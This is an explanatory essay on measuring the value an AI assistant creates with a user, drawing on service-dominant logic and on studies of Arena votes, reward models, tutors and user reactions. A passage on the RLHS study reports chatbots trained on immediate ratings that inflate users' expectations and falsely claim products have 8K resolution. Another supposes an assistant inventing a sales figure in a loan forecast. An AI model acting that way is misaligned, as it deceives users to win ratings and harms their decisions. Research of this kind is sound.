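# Measuring the value an AI assistant creates with a user rather than for them

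## What does it mean to create value with a user?

An AI assistant is a language-model system that a person works with through conversation or by handing it tasks. Developers and researchers mostly judge how helpful an assistant is by scoring what it produces, such as an answer, a draft or a working program. These scores are output-centred metrics, which don't measure what the user then does with the output. Leading researchers in service research, a branch of marketing with roots in the 1970s, hold that a product or service benefits nobody until a person uses it, and that the benefit then depends on what she knows and what she is trying to do. On this view, an assistant's output is only one of several things that determine how much the user benefits.

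A woman who owns a bicycle shop wants to borrow €30,000 to fit out a repair workshop. Her bank asks for a written application with a twelve-month cash-flow forecast, which she has never had to write. She tells an assistant what the shop sells, gives it last year's total takings and asks for a draft. The draft reads well but spreads her sales evenly over the year, and she knows that sales in January and February barely cover the rent. She types in the winter figures and the assistant redoes the forecast. After copying the text into her word processor, she deletes a promise to hire a mechanic, which she doesn't plan to do, and sends the application. A loan officer rings with a question about the winter months, the bank decides some weeks later, and the following year she needs a second loan.

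A grader who scores the final text can judge whether it is clear and complete and whether the forecast adds up, but can't tell that the winter figures came from her. If the assistant had guessed at a seasonal dip unprompted, the text and its score might have been the same, but she might have had less to say to the loan officer. The score also can't reflect the bank's decision or whether she can write the second application by herself, because both come later. Grading the whole conversation would help a little because it includes the winter correction, but it would still miss the deleted sentence about the mechanic.

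### How developers train and grade assistants

These gaps matter more because developers use scores to train assistants as well as to rank them. A developer begins with a model that has learned to predict text and then adjusts it towards responses people like. This usually relies on preference comparisons, in which a person or a model judges which of two responses is better. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response a number, r, to predict which one people will prefer. In the most common formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If the numbers are equal, the odds are even, and if A's number is higher by 2, about 88 people in 100 would pick A. The developer then trains the assistant towards responses with high numbers. When a task has a checkable answer, as when code must pass a set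 of tests, developers can reward success on the check instead. They often grade the finished assistant with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses or conversations.

An annotator comparing two drafts of the loan application could not know about January, and might well prefer the even forecast because it looks tidier. The shop owner has the facts and would choose better, but she would also have to choose before hearing from the bank.

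### Value in exchange and value in use

Economists have long distinguished value-in-exchange, the quantity of other goods a thing can buy, from value-in-use, the benefit a person gets from using it for her own ends in her own circumstances. Grönroos and Ravald (2009), in *Marketing and the Logic of Service*, trace the distinction to Adam Smith. Price measures value-in-exchange for a single sale, and market share measures it for a whole market. An AI company's subscription fees and user counts also measure value-in-exchange. Grönroos and Ravald draw on the economist Gary Becker, who treated the household as a small producer that makes utility out of the goods, services and information that firms supply.

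Grönroos and Ravald therefore treat production and value creation as separate processes. A firm produces resources, sometimes with the customer's help. The customer then creates value by using them, though Grönroos and Ravald prefer to say that value "emerges" during use. She determines when that process begins and ends. For the shop owner, it may have begun when she first thought about a workshop, and it may run until she has repaid the loan. Her circumstances can also change the value while the resource stays the same. If a rival bank starts lending on the basis of a one-page online form, her careful application loses most of its value.

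Grönroos defines value for customers as a state in which, after a firm has assisted them, "they are or feel better off than before". Two parts of this definition make value difficult to measure. First, being better off is different from feeling better off, and what users say about an assistant can conflict with what happens to them. Second, "than before" is a weak baseline. With a finished application, the shop owner is better off than she was that morning, even if she could have written an equally good one alone in the same time. To credit the assistant with the improvement, an evaluator has to compare her with someone like her who worked without it, which the definition doesn't require.

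### The premises of service-dominant logic

The best-known version of this thinking is service-dominant logic, which the marketing scholars Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch introduced in 2004. They use "service", in the singular, to mean one party applying its knowledge and skill to benefit another, and they regard goods as a way of delivering service. They set the theory out as a list of premises, which they reworded in *Service-dominant logic* (2007) and again in *Institutions and axioms* (2015). The current list has eleven premises, five of which are axioms.

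One of Vargo and Lusch's premises, in its 2007 wording, is that a firm "cannot deliver value, but only offer value propositions". A value proposition is what a provider offers as a possible source of value, before anyone has used it. The assistant's draft is a value proposition, however good it is, so an output-centred metric scores a value proposition. Vargo and Lusch claim only that the firm cannot create the value unilaterally, and they caution against reading the premise to mean that the firm's part ends once it has made the offer.

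The premise that all social and economic actors are "resource integrators" helps show who else is needed to create value. Vargo and Lusch first wrote it about organisations, but saw almost at once that it applied equally to individuals and households. The shop owner combines the assistant's prose with her own ledger, the bank's form, perhaps a tax return her accountant prepared, and whatever goodwill she has with the loan officer. Without the ledger, the same assistant would be worth much less to her.

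A further axiom says that the beneficiary determines value "uniquely and phenomenologically", which means, roughly, as she lives through it. Vargo and Lusch preferred "phenomenologically" to "experientially" because they had found that talk of experience made people think of a "Disneyworld event". Two shop owners can get quite different value from the same draft, which is a serious problem for anyone grading drafts. Read strictly, the axiom seems too strong, and it is a problem for nearly every other measure too. A loan that comes through would count as value only insofar as the shop owner experienced it as such, and a mistake in the forecast that she never noticed would not reduce that value until she felt its effects. Vargo and Lusch themselves describe co-creation as actions by which people contribute to each other's wellbeing, and an outsider can often observe at least part of a person's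 wellbeing. The theory does not really settle whether value is what the user experiences or what happens to her, so an evaluator has to decide which to measure, or measure both.

### Co-production, co-creation and co-destruction

In 2004 Vargo and Lusch wrote that the customer is always a "co-producer". They soon replaced the term with "co-creator of value", blaming their first choice on a business vocabulary developed around making goods. By 2015 they had decided that "co-creator of value" was also misleading, because it suggested that only a firm and a customer were involved. The current axiom is that many actors co-create value, always including the beneficiary.

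Co-production, the abandoned term, is still used in a narrower sense for the user's part in making the thing that is offered, or in Vargo and Lusch's phrase "participation in the development of the core offering itself". The shop owner co-produces when she types in her winter figures. Value co-creation is the joint process by which provider and user create value-in-use, and it includes everything from her first message to the finished workshop. Users can co-produce a great deal or not at all, but according to Vargo and Lusch they cannot opt out of co-creation, because a person who uses what others have made is already taking part in it.

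They complain that readers keep mistaking this description for advice that firms should involve their customers more. The point also applies to assistants. Counting a user's messages or edits measures co-production, not co-creation, and more co-production is not better in itself. If the shop owner had uploaded her monthly accounts and received a correct forecast at the first attempt, she would have co-produced less and saved an evening. She might also have understood the forecast less well when the loan officer called. Finding out which effect is larger requires studying users, because the premises don't help predict it.

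Vargo and Lusch acknowledged that limit in 2007, when they wrote that service-dominant logic is not a theory, if a theory has to explain and predict, and called it a mindset, "a lens through which to look at" exchange. If value is always co-created, then co-creation was present in both the shop owner's best conversation with the assistant and her worst, so an evaluator cannot use its presence to rank the two. The evaluator can still ask how much value arose and for whom, or what each side contributed. Researchers outside this school often use "co-creation" for some of these narrower things, though not consistently.

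The premises also sound optimistic, but an interaction can leave at least one party worse off, which is called value co-destruction. Suppose the assistant had filled a gap in the accounts with a plausible sales figure and the shop owner, who was tired, let it stand. The bank lends on the resulting false forecast, and she cannot keep up the repayments. She and the bank both lose, and her carelessness contributed along with the assistant's. A grader reading the application would have found nothing wrong. In a milder case, the bank spots the figure and turns her down, and she loses some weeks and some credibility.

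### Where the provider's part begins and ends

The Finnish scholars Christian Grönroos and Päivi Voima objected in 2013 that "co-creation" had become a metaphor. If everybody co-creates everything, they argued, nobody can say what the firm does and what the customer does. They divided value creation into three spheres. Hanken describes these in *The Academy of Marketing Science-Parasuraman Best JAMS Paper Award for Long-term Impact*, a notice of a prize their article later won, as a provider sphere closed to the customer, a customer sphere closed to the provider, and a joint sphere. In the provider sphere, the firm makes resources that may later be useful, which Grönroos and Ravald call facilitating value. In the customer sphere, the customer creates value-in-use on her own. The firm gets the chance to co-create value with her only in the joint sphere, where the two interact directly.

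The steps of the loan example fall into the spheres as follows.

| Step | Sphere | What a grader of the final text can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the assistant | Provider | The quality of the writing and the sums |
| She decides what to borrow and looks up her takings | Customer | The amount |
| She describes the shop and the assistant drafts | Joint | The draft, as later revised |
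| She supplies the winter figures and the assistant redoes the forecast | Joint | The figures, but not where they came from |
| She deletes the promise to hire a mechanic | Customer | Nothing |
| She answers the loan officer's question | Customer | Nothing |
| The bank decides, and she builds the workshop or does not | Customer, with the bank | Nothing |
| She writes the second application alone | Customer | Nothing |

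Most of what she cares about happens in the customer sphere, which the developer cannot observe unless she or a researcher reports back. Two steps fit the scheme poorly. The bank is neither provider nor customer in her dealings with the assistant, so its decision has no natural place in a two-party model. The drafting step is also less clearly joint than it looks. If she hands over the whole job and the assistant works unattended for an hour, they interact directly only when she makes the request and when it delivers the result, and the hour between arguably belongs to the provider sphere.

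Vargo and Lusch answered the objection in 2015. They found the difference between "co-creating" and "facilitating" value "essentially incomprehensible", because more than one actor contributes in both, and wrote that if they had misstated the extent of co-creation, they had understated it. They pointed out that interaction means reciprocal influence, which can pass through an object or a shared rule without the parties meeting. They also accused Grönroos and Voima of reviving the old division between goods and services, and asked what a face-to-face encounter with a firm could mean in a digital world.

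The last of these complaints is mistaken. The passage they quote from Grönroos and Voima defines the core of interaction as "a physical, virtual, or mental contact" through which the provider can engage with the customer's practices, and a conversation with an assistant fits that definition. Vargo and Lusch have the better case on the number of parties, as the bank example shows, but they seem wrong that the distinction has no practical consequences. During the conversation, the assistant can ask the shop owner whether her sales vary by season. Once she has closed the window, it can't ask her anything, and its developer will not learn what the loan officer said. The boundary of the joint sphere is thus also the boundary of what a developer can influence as it happens and record in a transcript. Grönroos and Ravald made the related point in 2009 that a firm that interacts with its customers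 can do more than make propositions, because it can act on how well they are fulfilled.

Grönroos and Ravald observe that a customer sometimes becomes a provider, for instance by telling a firm about failures in its processes. When the shop owner corrects the winter months, she improves her own application, and if the developer trains on conversations, she may also improve the assistant. Grönroos and Ravald add that the firm does not normally pay for this service, and they advise keeping the two roles apart in the analysis even when both parties play both. This advice is sound for an evaluator, because any value the developer gets from her corrections is not part of the value she obtained.

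### Intelligence as a property of the whole system

In 2026 Vargo, with Heiko Wieland and Melissa Akaka, extended service-dominant logic to AI. They say marketing scholars have mostly treated intelligence as something a machine has, and they propose treating it as a property of the service ecosystem. In service-dominant logic, a service ecosystem is a largely self-adjusting system of actors who exchange service under shared rules and norms.

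Vargo, Wieland and Akaka start from definitions of intelligence. Psychologists and computer scientists disagree about what it is, but they keep coming back to adaptation, the ability to meet goals in changing surroundings. Adaptation takes place between a thing and its surroundings, so one cannot understand it by studying the thing alone. Vargo, Wieland and Akaka also argue that the capacities of people and machines form within an interaction rather than existing beforehand. They call this "intra-action", a term they take from the theorist Karen Barad. They define adaptation as the adjustments a system makes, and intelligence as the capacity that produces them. They accept that an assistant needs chips and algorithms but deny that these are intelligent by themselves.

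The loan example partly supports this view. No single party had the ability to produce a forecast that the bank would accept. The shop owner did not know the form, the assistant did not know about January, and the bank's lending rules determined what was acceptable. The further claim, that the parties bring no abilities of their own to the interaction, is harder to accept. It does not follow from the fact that an ability appears only in an interaction, and the shop owner knew her winter was bad before she opened the assistant.

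For measurement, the extension is useful mainly as a guide to where to look. It favors following user and assistant together over time rather than testing the assistant in isolation, because what each can do may change as they work. Vargo, Wieland and Akaka offer several propositions for future research, including that value co-creation with AI emerges through distributed learning. They suggest studying this through ethnography, digital traces, simulations and experiments. They also concede that no single study can observe an entire ecosystem, which leaves each researcher to decide what part of it to study.

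Their work is conceptual and reports no data, and they present the propositions as aids to building theory, explicitly not as hypotheses. They offer no unit of value and no rule for dividing a result between a user and her assistant. The one number they suggest, tentatively, is the growth of world GDP, as a sign of how well societies adapt. This is an odd choice for this school, because GDP adds up production largely at market prices and so measures value-in-exchange. It would count the shop owner's subscription to the assistant whether or not the application did her any good.

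An evaluator can in practice still compare what the shop owner can do with and without the assistant, though the comparison may seem meaningless on their view that her capacities exist only in her relations with other actors. A researcher can give an assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of shop owners and compare how the two halves fare with their banks. This experiment estimates what happens when one element of the system changes, and the researcher doesn't have to decide where the intelligence resides to run it.

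## What do helpfulness scores measure, and what do they leave out?

A preference comparison takes about a minute, whereas comparing shop owners who have an assistant with those who don't takes months, because someone has to wait for the banks. The best-known public collection of preference comparisons is Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models, and then vote for the one they prefer, declare a tie or reject both.

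### How votes become a ranking

Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for analysing paired comparisons. The formula is the one developers use for reward models, except that r now stands for the strength of a whole language model instead of the appeal of a single response:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 votes against B, odds of 3 to 2, and B wins 60 of its 90 votes against C, odds of 2 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain, so A should beat C at 3 to 1, or 75% of the time, although nobody has yet compared the two. If r_C is 0, then r_B is 0.69 and r_A is 1.10. Suppose 100 visitors then compare A with C and only 65 choose A. No three values of r fit all these results exactly, so the software finds the values that make the recorded votes most likely. With r_C still 0,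 they are about 0.78 for A and 0.52 for B, so the model predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, A beats B 56% and B beats C 63%. Sorting the models by r gives the ranking.

Arena converts these numbers to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Most gaps between models are much smaller. In mid-November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. Visitors shown both would pick the leader about 53 times in 100. Kimi K3, a Chinese model in 22nd place with 1488 points, would win about 44 votes in 100 against the leader. IT之家 notes that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences, not tested ability.

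A model's rank is also a poor guide to the quality of any single response. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and had an LLM judge score every response for accuracy from 0 to 10. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in these scores, and the rest was between responses from the same model.

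### What moves a vote

Fradkin and colleagues also estimated how much each feature of a response affects the vote. For a user with average tastes, a response with a perfect accuracy score beats one scored 7, with the same length and style, only 57% of the time. Accuracy matters more lower down the scale, where a 7 wins 73% of the time against a 3. A response that is one standard deviation longer than its rival, and otherwise the same, wins 60% of the time. By these estimates, a response scored 7 would narrowly beat one with a perfect score that was one standard deviation shorter. About 16% of users seem to give accuracy no weight, though errors by the LLM judge may explain some of that.

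A single ranking also hides differences between users. The average user slightly prefers a response with a table, but 42% of users prefer one without. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's Arena-like website of the same name, acknowledges that some of the site's voters may not read both responses and that a model may seem more reliable because it replies faster.

Asking people what they want from an assistant may not work much better. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a piece of writing, slightly ahead of the effort it would take. Their actual choices depended mostly on effort and had almost no relation to urgency.

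### Voting before use

Even a careful voter who knows her own tastes votes before she has used the response. If value is value-in-use, she can only predict it, based on beliefs the assistant has just influenced. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this prediction "foresight value", meaning the benefit a person expects given what she believes after the conversation.

Suppose a buyer needs a television with 8K resolution. A set with 8K is worth +1 to her, a set without it is worth −1, and the one she is looking at has a 10% chance of having it. Buying it is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 to her on average. If a chatbot assures her that the set has 8K and she becomes 90% sure, she expects +0.8 and rates the chatbot highly. A developer who trains on such ratings rewards the chatbot for raising her expectations, whether or not the set has 8K.

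Liang and colleagues tested this with 200 people in ten online shopping scenarios. Each participant had a requirement to meet, but the products' features were hidden, so participants had to ask a chatbot about them. Liang and colleagues had trained one group's chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other group's on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out whether the product met the requirement. A language model supplied both sets of ratings. Participants rated their chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again once buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

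| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Utility here is −1 for a product that fails the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price at which the buyer could have met the requirement, divided by what she paid. Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one harmed them on average. Higher early ratings went with higher utility among users of the second chatbot but had no detectable relation to it among users of the first. Whether a rating tracks value thus seems to depend partly on how the developer trained the assistant, which someone reading the ratings may not know. Liang and colleagues used a small, now old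 model and wrote the chatbot's replies in advance, so their experiment shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it happens with today's assistants.

### The Planorama experiment

Even when responses are honest, a voter can pick the less helpful one because she can't tell which will help her more. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Planorama, a website on which 126 people answered 300 questions by following step-by-step plans. Half of the questions were maths word problems, and half were trivia questions, such as where the first tsar was born, that required several facts. Language models wrote two plans for each question and were told not to reveal the answer.

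For each question, most participants first read both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. The website then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice. They followed it step by step, using a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, with a limit of three minutes. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was correct and how long it took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

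Random assignment stops people from sorting themselves between plans, but a person could use only one plan per question, because afterwards she knew the answer. Only eight or nine people, on average, followed each plan, and one plan might happen to get the better solvers. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. They treated each question with each of its plans as a separate test item:

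P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when she uses that plan, and γ is how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. With γ at 1, a person whose skill is 0.5 has a 73% chance of answering correctly with a plan whose β is −0.5 and a 50% chance with one whose β is 0.5. The question is the same under both plans, so a difference in β reflects the plans. A second equation relates θ and β to the time taken for correct answers. The plan with the lower β counts as more helpful.

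Balepur and colleagues then checked how often various signals picked out the more helpful plan. Guessing would get 50%.

| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| The plan most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| The plan GPT-4o preferred as an LLM judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| The plan GPT-4o did better with when it answered the question itself | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| The plans six reward models preferred | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

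With 150 pairs in each subject, luck can shift these figures by about eight points either way, so users' preferences were hardly distinguishable from coin tosses. The reward models were better at predicting what users liked. One of them, Skywork-Reward, matched users' preferences in about two-thirds of pairs in both subjects, but picked the plan that helped them in barely more than half. Training an assistant with it would probably produce plans that people like but that help them no more than before.

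One reason to doubt these figures is that each plan was attempted only eight or nine times, so some of the labels saying which plan helped more must be wrong. Wrong labels pull every signal's measured agreement with help towards 50%, but they would have to be very common to hide a strong relationship. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the true agreement between preference and help would be about 54% in maths and 61% in trivia.

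Balepur and colleagues also made a comparison that depends less on these labels. They found little difference in accuracy or speed between people who happened to receive the plan they had picked and people who received the other one. This also counts against the idea that people know what helps them personally and merely disagree with the majority. Participants may have had some sense of which plans were quick, since the preferred plan was the faster one in 61% of maths pairs.

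### Why people picked the worse plan

Users liked plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia, they also liked plans that repeated words from the question. None of these features predicted which maths plans helped, though shorter plans helped somewhat in trivia.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that nobody could see without trying them. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one user tried it, the search engine returned an irrelevant page. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it got the answer.

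Attractive wording also misled people. For a question about the director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his "major films". Searching for the first phrase led five of them to *John Carter*, a flop.

In other cases, people seem to have stuck to a familiar method. In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots in each, and users had to find how many three-pointers she averages per game. Most users preferred the plan that works out the totals for all 15 games first and divides at the end, but only 30% of those given that plan were right at the first attempt. Everyone given the other plan, which divides first and then works with a single game (23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points, or three shots), got it right.

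Both basketball plans are mathematically sound, which seems to be typical. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by users and GPT-4o on the least helpful plans and found that most failures came from mistakes in carrying out correct steps. One user, for example, miscounted the letters in "Jessica". Scoring the plans for correctness would also have missed these failures. In Vargo and Lusch's terms, a plan is a value proposition, and here much of its value depended on how easily a hurried person could follow it.

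Planorama tested only questions that take a few minutes and have one right answer, whereas a loan application takes an evening and may succeed in several forms. The plans came from 2024 models and withheld answers that an ordinary assistant would give. People may be better at judging help with work they know well, but Planorama did not test this.

### What a user can judge, and when

The draft loan application has three kinds of qualities, which differ in how easily a user can judge them. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can check before buying, from experience qualities, which she discovers by using the product. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which are hard to judge even after use. An example is whether a car needed the repair that a garage sold its owner.

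| Kind of quality | Example in the draft | When the shop owner can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Its length, layout and tone | As she reads it |
| Experience | Whether the forecast stands up to the loan officer's questions | When the loan officer rings |
| Credence | Whether a different type of loan would have suited a seasonal business better | Perhaps never, without expert advice |

A vote is reasonable evidence of search qualities. The voter has to guess at experience and credence qualities, and she may well base her guess on search qualities such as length or tidiness, as Planorama's users seem to have done.

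The same quality can fall into different categories for different people. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, adapted the three categories to describe what someone needs before she can say what she wants. She needs only a direct question for a search feature, examples for an experience feature, and an explanation for a credence feature. The researchers had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten of its features. Participants who couldn't answer could request examples or an explanation, and everyone did so at least once. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same category for everyone. Similarly, the accuracy of the January forecast is a search quality for the shop owner but not for an annotator.

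Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea, with simulated users who begin with only a few formed preferences. An assistant talks with the user for up to five turns and recommends five items, from which the user picks one. The pair succeeds only if the right item is on the list and the user recognises it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received a full list of preferences at the start, but when it worked with one of these users, the pair succeeded only 27.6% of the time. They attributed the failures to reports that left out or misstated features, and to conversations that taught the user too little to recognise the right item. A grader who checked only whether the list contained the right item would miss the second problem.

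Experts can judge some qualities that users would struggle to judge, such as whether an account of contract law is sound. Salinas et al. (2026) had sixteen American law professors compare answers to 40 questions from contracts courses, without knowing which came from language models and which from other professors. Over 2,918 comparisons, they rated the models' answers far above the other professors'. But the professors doing the rating weren't trying to learn contract law, so their ratings don't show whether a student would learn more from the answers they preferred.

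### Scores for tutors

This gap between a good explanation and a student who has learned something is common in research on AI tutors. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and found that researchers often grade how well a tutor teaches but much less often measure whether students learn. Evidence that students remember the material later, or can apply it to new problems, is rarer still. Studies with real students do find that tutors can improve learning, but the results depend on how the tutor teaches, how engaged the student is and how the researchers measure learning.

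The grades may also miss what matters to students' results. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 responses to 203 students on a university course by how directly each response helped. More than 95% either explained the material or solved the problem outright. Lee and Park found that the level of help added little to predictions of the students' marks in three later exams after they controlled for earlier achievement and the students' behavior in the conversations. This is weak evidence that the level of help doesn't matter, because the responses were so alike that an effect would have been hard to find. Still, a score for teaching style needs checking against learning as much as a helpfulness score does.

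Students' own ratings have a different problem, because a tutor could earn a high one without teaching anything. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), a study of feedback on failed student submissions, the top rating was "helpful, all fixed", which a tutor could earn by handing over the corrected work. The study does not claim that the ratings reflect learning. Measuring learning would require testing what students can do unaided.

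### Predicting the user's own reaction

Most LLM judges and paid annotators rate responses to requests that somebody else made. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built *UXBench* to better capture the view of the person who made the request. Its 7,400 cases come from logs that users of a popular Chinese assistant agreed to share. In one task, a model reads a conversation and predicts whether the user reacted well or badly to the last response.

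Few users report dissatisfaction directly. Hong and colleagues found only 65 clicks on the dislike button in a sample of 40,000 conversations, so they also looked for behaviour that suggests dissatisfaction, such as repeating a question or replying too soon to have read a long response. These signs are ambiguous, because a person may repeat a question for other reasons.

On a test set split evenly between good and bad reactions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the 26 general-purpose models, at 75.3%. It recognised 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 labelled nearly every reaction good and recognised only 11.6% of the bad ones. Hong and colleagues suspect that models tend to look for factual errors, whereas many of these users disliked responses for being long-winded or tactless. Asking a model to infer what sort of person the user was before deciding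 raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 percentage points across the five models they tested.

Hong and colleagues also trained a judge model on about 17,000 real reactions. It was 77.2% accurate and identified 72.4% of the bad reactions, so a model can partly learn to predict how users react. They then used it to grade new responses to requests that had gone badly the first time. The judge rated 57.1% of responses from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, as satisfactory, and newer models did only moderately better than older ones. Because the judge is wrong nearly a quarter of the time, these grades contain errors too. Hong and colleagues checked the judge against human experts on only 30 pairs in each of three settings.

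UXBench improves on Arena-style votes because the person reacting has a real purpose and knows her own circumstances. But she still usually reacts during the conversation, before she has heard from the loan officer. A person may also enjoy a conversation in which she relied too much on the assistant's judgement instead of her own.

### The case for scoring outputs

Output-centred metrics are cheap and repeatable. Planorama's user study cost $4,000 for 300 short questions, and a new set of plans would require new participants. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, ran 26 models on the same cases and can test the next one as soon as it comes out. A developer comparing dozens of versions in a week can't recruit a fresh group of shop owners for each, and should check a version for obvious faults before trying it on them.

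A score can be repeatable and still be inaccurate. When Hong and colleagues replaced their trained judge with one of Google's Gemini models, the share of DeepSeek R1's responses rated good rose from 39.5% to 93.3%. The developer has to use the same judge each time and know its biases.

Another advantage of output scores is that they isolate the part of the result a developer controls. The bank may refuse the shop owner because interest rates have risen, or accept a poor application because the loan officer knows her. Such luck averages out over many users, but in a small group it can hide a real improvement in the assistant.

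A bad output also rarely helps anyone. Fradkin and colleagues found that users almost never choose a response with an accuracy score of 0, and Arena's voters rejected both responses in about 15% of comparisons. The shop owner's first forecast was an exception. It was wrong and still saved her work, but only because she knew enough to correct it. A user who knows less is unlikely to benefit unless the output is accurate.

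These arguments better support using output scores to reject bad responses than to choose between good ones. Among the top models, accuracy changes few votes and the gaps are small, so style can decide the order. A score's usefulness also depends on what it checks. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. A shopper could not have known this, but an automatic comparison with the product list would have caught the false claim at once.

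## Can questionnaires from service research measure co-created value?

To find out whether the shop owner benefited, a researcher could ask her. Service researchers have done this for years with questionnaires, in which customers rate their agreement with a list of statements, usually from 1 to 7. If, as Vargo and Lusch hold, the beneficiary determines value as she experiences it, nobody is better placed to report it. Researchers can also give her the questionnaire after the bank has decided, which isn't possible with a vote on Arena. But in many questionnaires on "co-creation", most of the statements are about something other than value.

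### Two halves of one concept

In 2016 the marketing scholars Ranjan and Read reviewed 149 papers on value co-creation and identified two main parts of the concept, co-production (the user's role in making what is offered) and value-in-use. They argued that the concept needs both, but 79% of the papers considered only one. They built a questionnaire that covers both and tested it in a study of consumer satisfaction.

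*How valuable are your customers in the brand value co-creation process?* (Merz, Zarantonello and Grappi, 2018) lists three elements of co-production (knowledge, equity and interaction) and three of value-in-use (experience, personalisation and relationship). For the shop owner, the co-production elements would roughly cover what she and the assistant told each other, how much say she had in the draft and how the exchange went. The value-in-use elements would cover what it was like to use the application, how well it fitted her own case and whether she felt any tie to the provider.

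Ranjan and Read call their instrument an index. In an ordinary scale, every item reflects the same underlying thing, so the answers should rise and fall together, and a researcher can drop an item without losing much. The items in an index add up to the thing itself, as rent and food add up to the cost of living, so dropping one changes what the index measures. An index fits co-creation better because a user can do a lot of the work and get little from it.

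For the same reason, a single total can mislead. If the assistant's first forecast had been right, the shop owner would have scored low on co-production and high on value-in-use. Another borrower who corrected six drafts but didn't get the loan might score high on co-production and low on value-in-use, and end up with the same total. An evaluator should report the two scores separately.

Makkonen, Aspara and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptual fragmentation in marketing science*, checked how often researchers use the whole concept. They collected 2,960 articles from 2004 to 2019 that cited or mentioned Vargo and Lusch, excluding any by Vargo or Lusch. Two trained students coded each article independently, agreeing 87% of the time on average, and placed it on one of four levels.

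| Level | What the article covers | All articles | Articles mainly about co-creation | Articles that only mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither part clearly | 24.1% | 0.9% | 51.6% |
| 1 | Collaboration on the value proposition | 23.4% | 19.9% | 23.8% |
| 2 | Value-in-use | 18.3% | 19.2% | 13.5% |
| 3 | Both | 34.2% | 60.0% | 11.2% |

Researchers have become more careful over time. The share of articles at the top level rose from 28% in 2007 to 40% in 2019, and the share at the bottom fell from 41% to 17%. Still, about two in five of the articles mainly about co-creation covered only one part. Quantitative articles scored slightly lower than others, even after Makkonen and colleagues allowed for how central the concept was to each article, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to borrow a questionnaire. Articles in higher-ranked journals also scored slightly lower, but the correlation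 is tiny (−0.053 in the table; the −0.56 in the text looks like a misprint).

Ranking value-in-use alone above collaboration alone is a judgement, though it fits the theory. A more practical limitation is that the levels describe what an article discusses, so an article can reach the top level by discussing both parts even if it measures only one.

### What customers do for a company

Yi and Gong (2013) developed the other well-known instrument over four studies in *Customer value co-creation behavior*. It measures two kinds of customer behaviour. Participation is what a service needs from its customers to work: seeking information, sharing information, behaving responsibly and interacting well with staff. Citizenship is voluntary and consists of giving feedback, recommending the company, helping other customers and tolerating mistakes.

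In *A latent approach in the fashion retailing context*, Lorenzo-Romero, Alarcón-del-Amo and Frasquet-Deltoro (2023) reworded the 29 items for fashion brands and gave them to 400 people in Spain who had taken part in a retailer's online co-creation. Rewriting three of these items again for an AI assistant shows how their meaning can shift.

| Item in the fashion survey | Rewritten for an AI assistant | What agreement could mean |
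|---|---|---|
| I gave the company the information it needed | I gave the assistant the information it needed | She supplied the facts that she knew mattered |
| I followed the company's directives | I followed the assistant's instructions | She cooperated, or she failed to check |
| I would be patient if the company made a mistake | I was patient when the assistant made a mistake | She corrected the mistake calmly, or she let it stand |

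The item on information carries over best, since it covers the winter sales figures. But the shop owner would probably agree with it just as strongly if she had forgotten to mention January, because she can't report an omission she hasn't noticed. A transcript would be better evidence of what she supplied.

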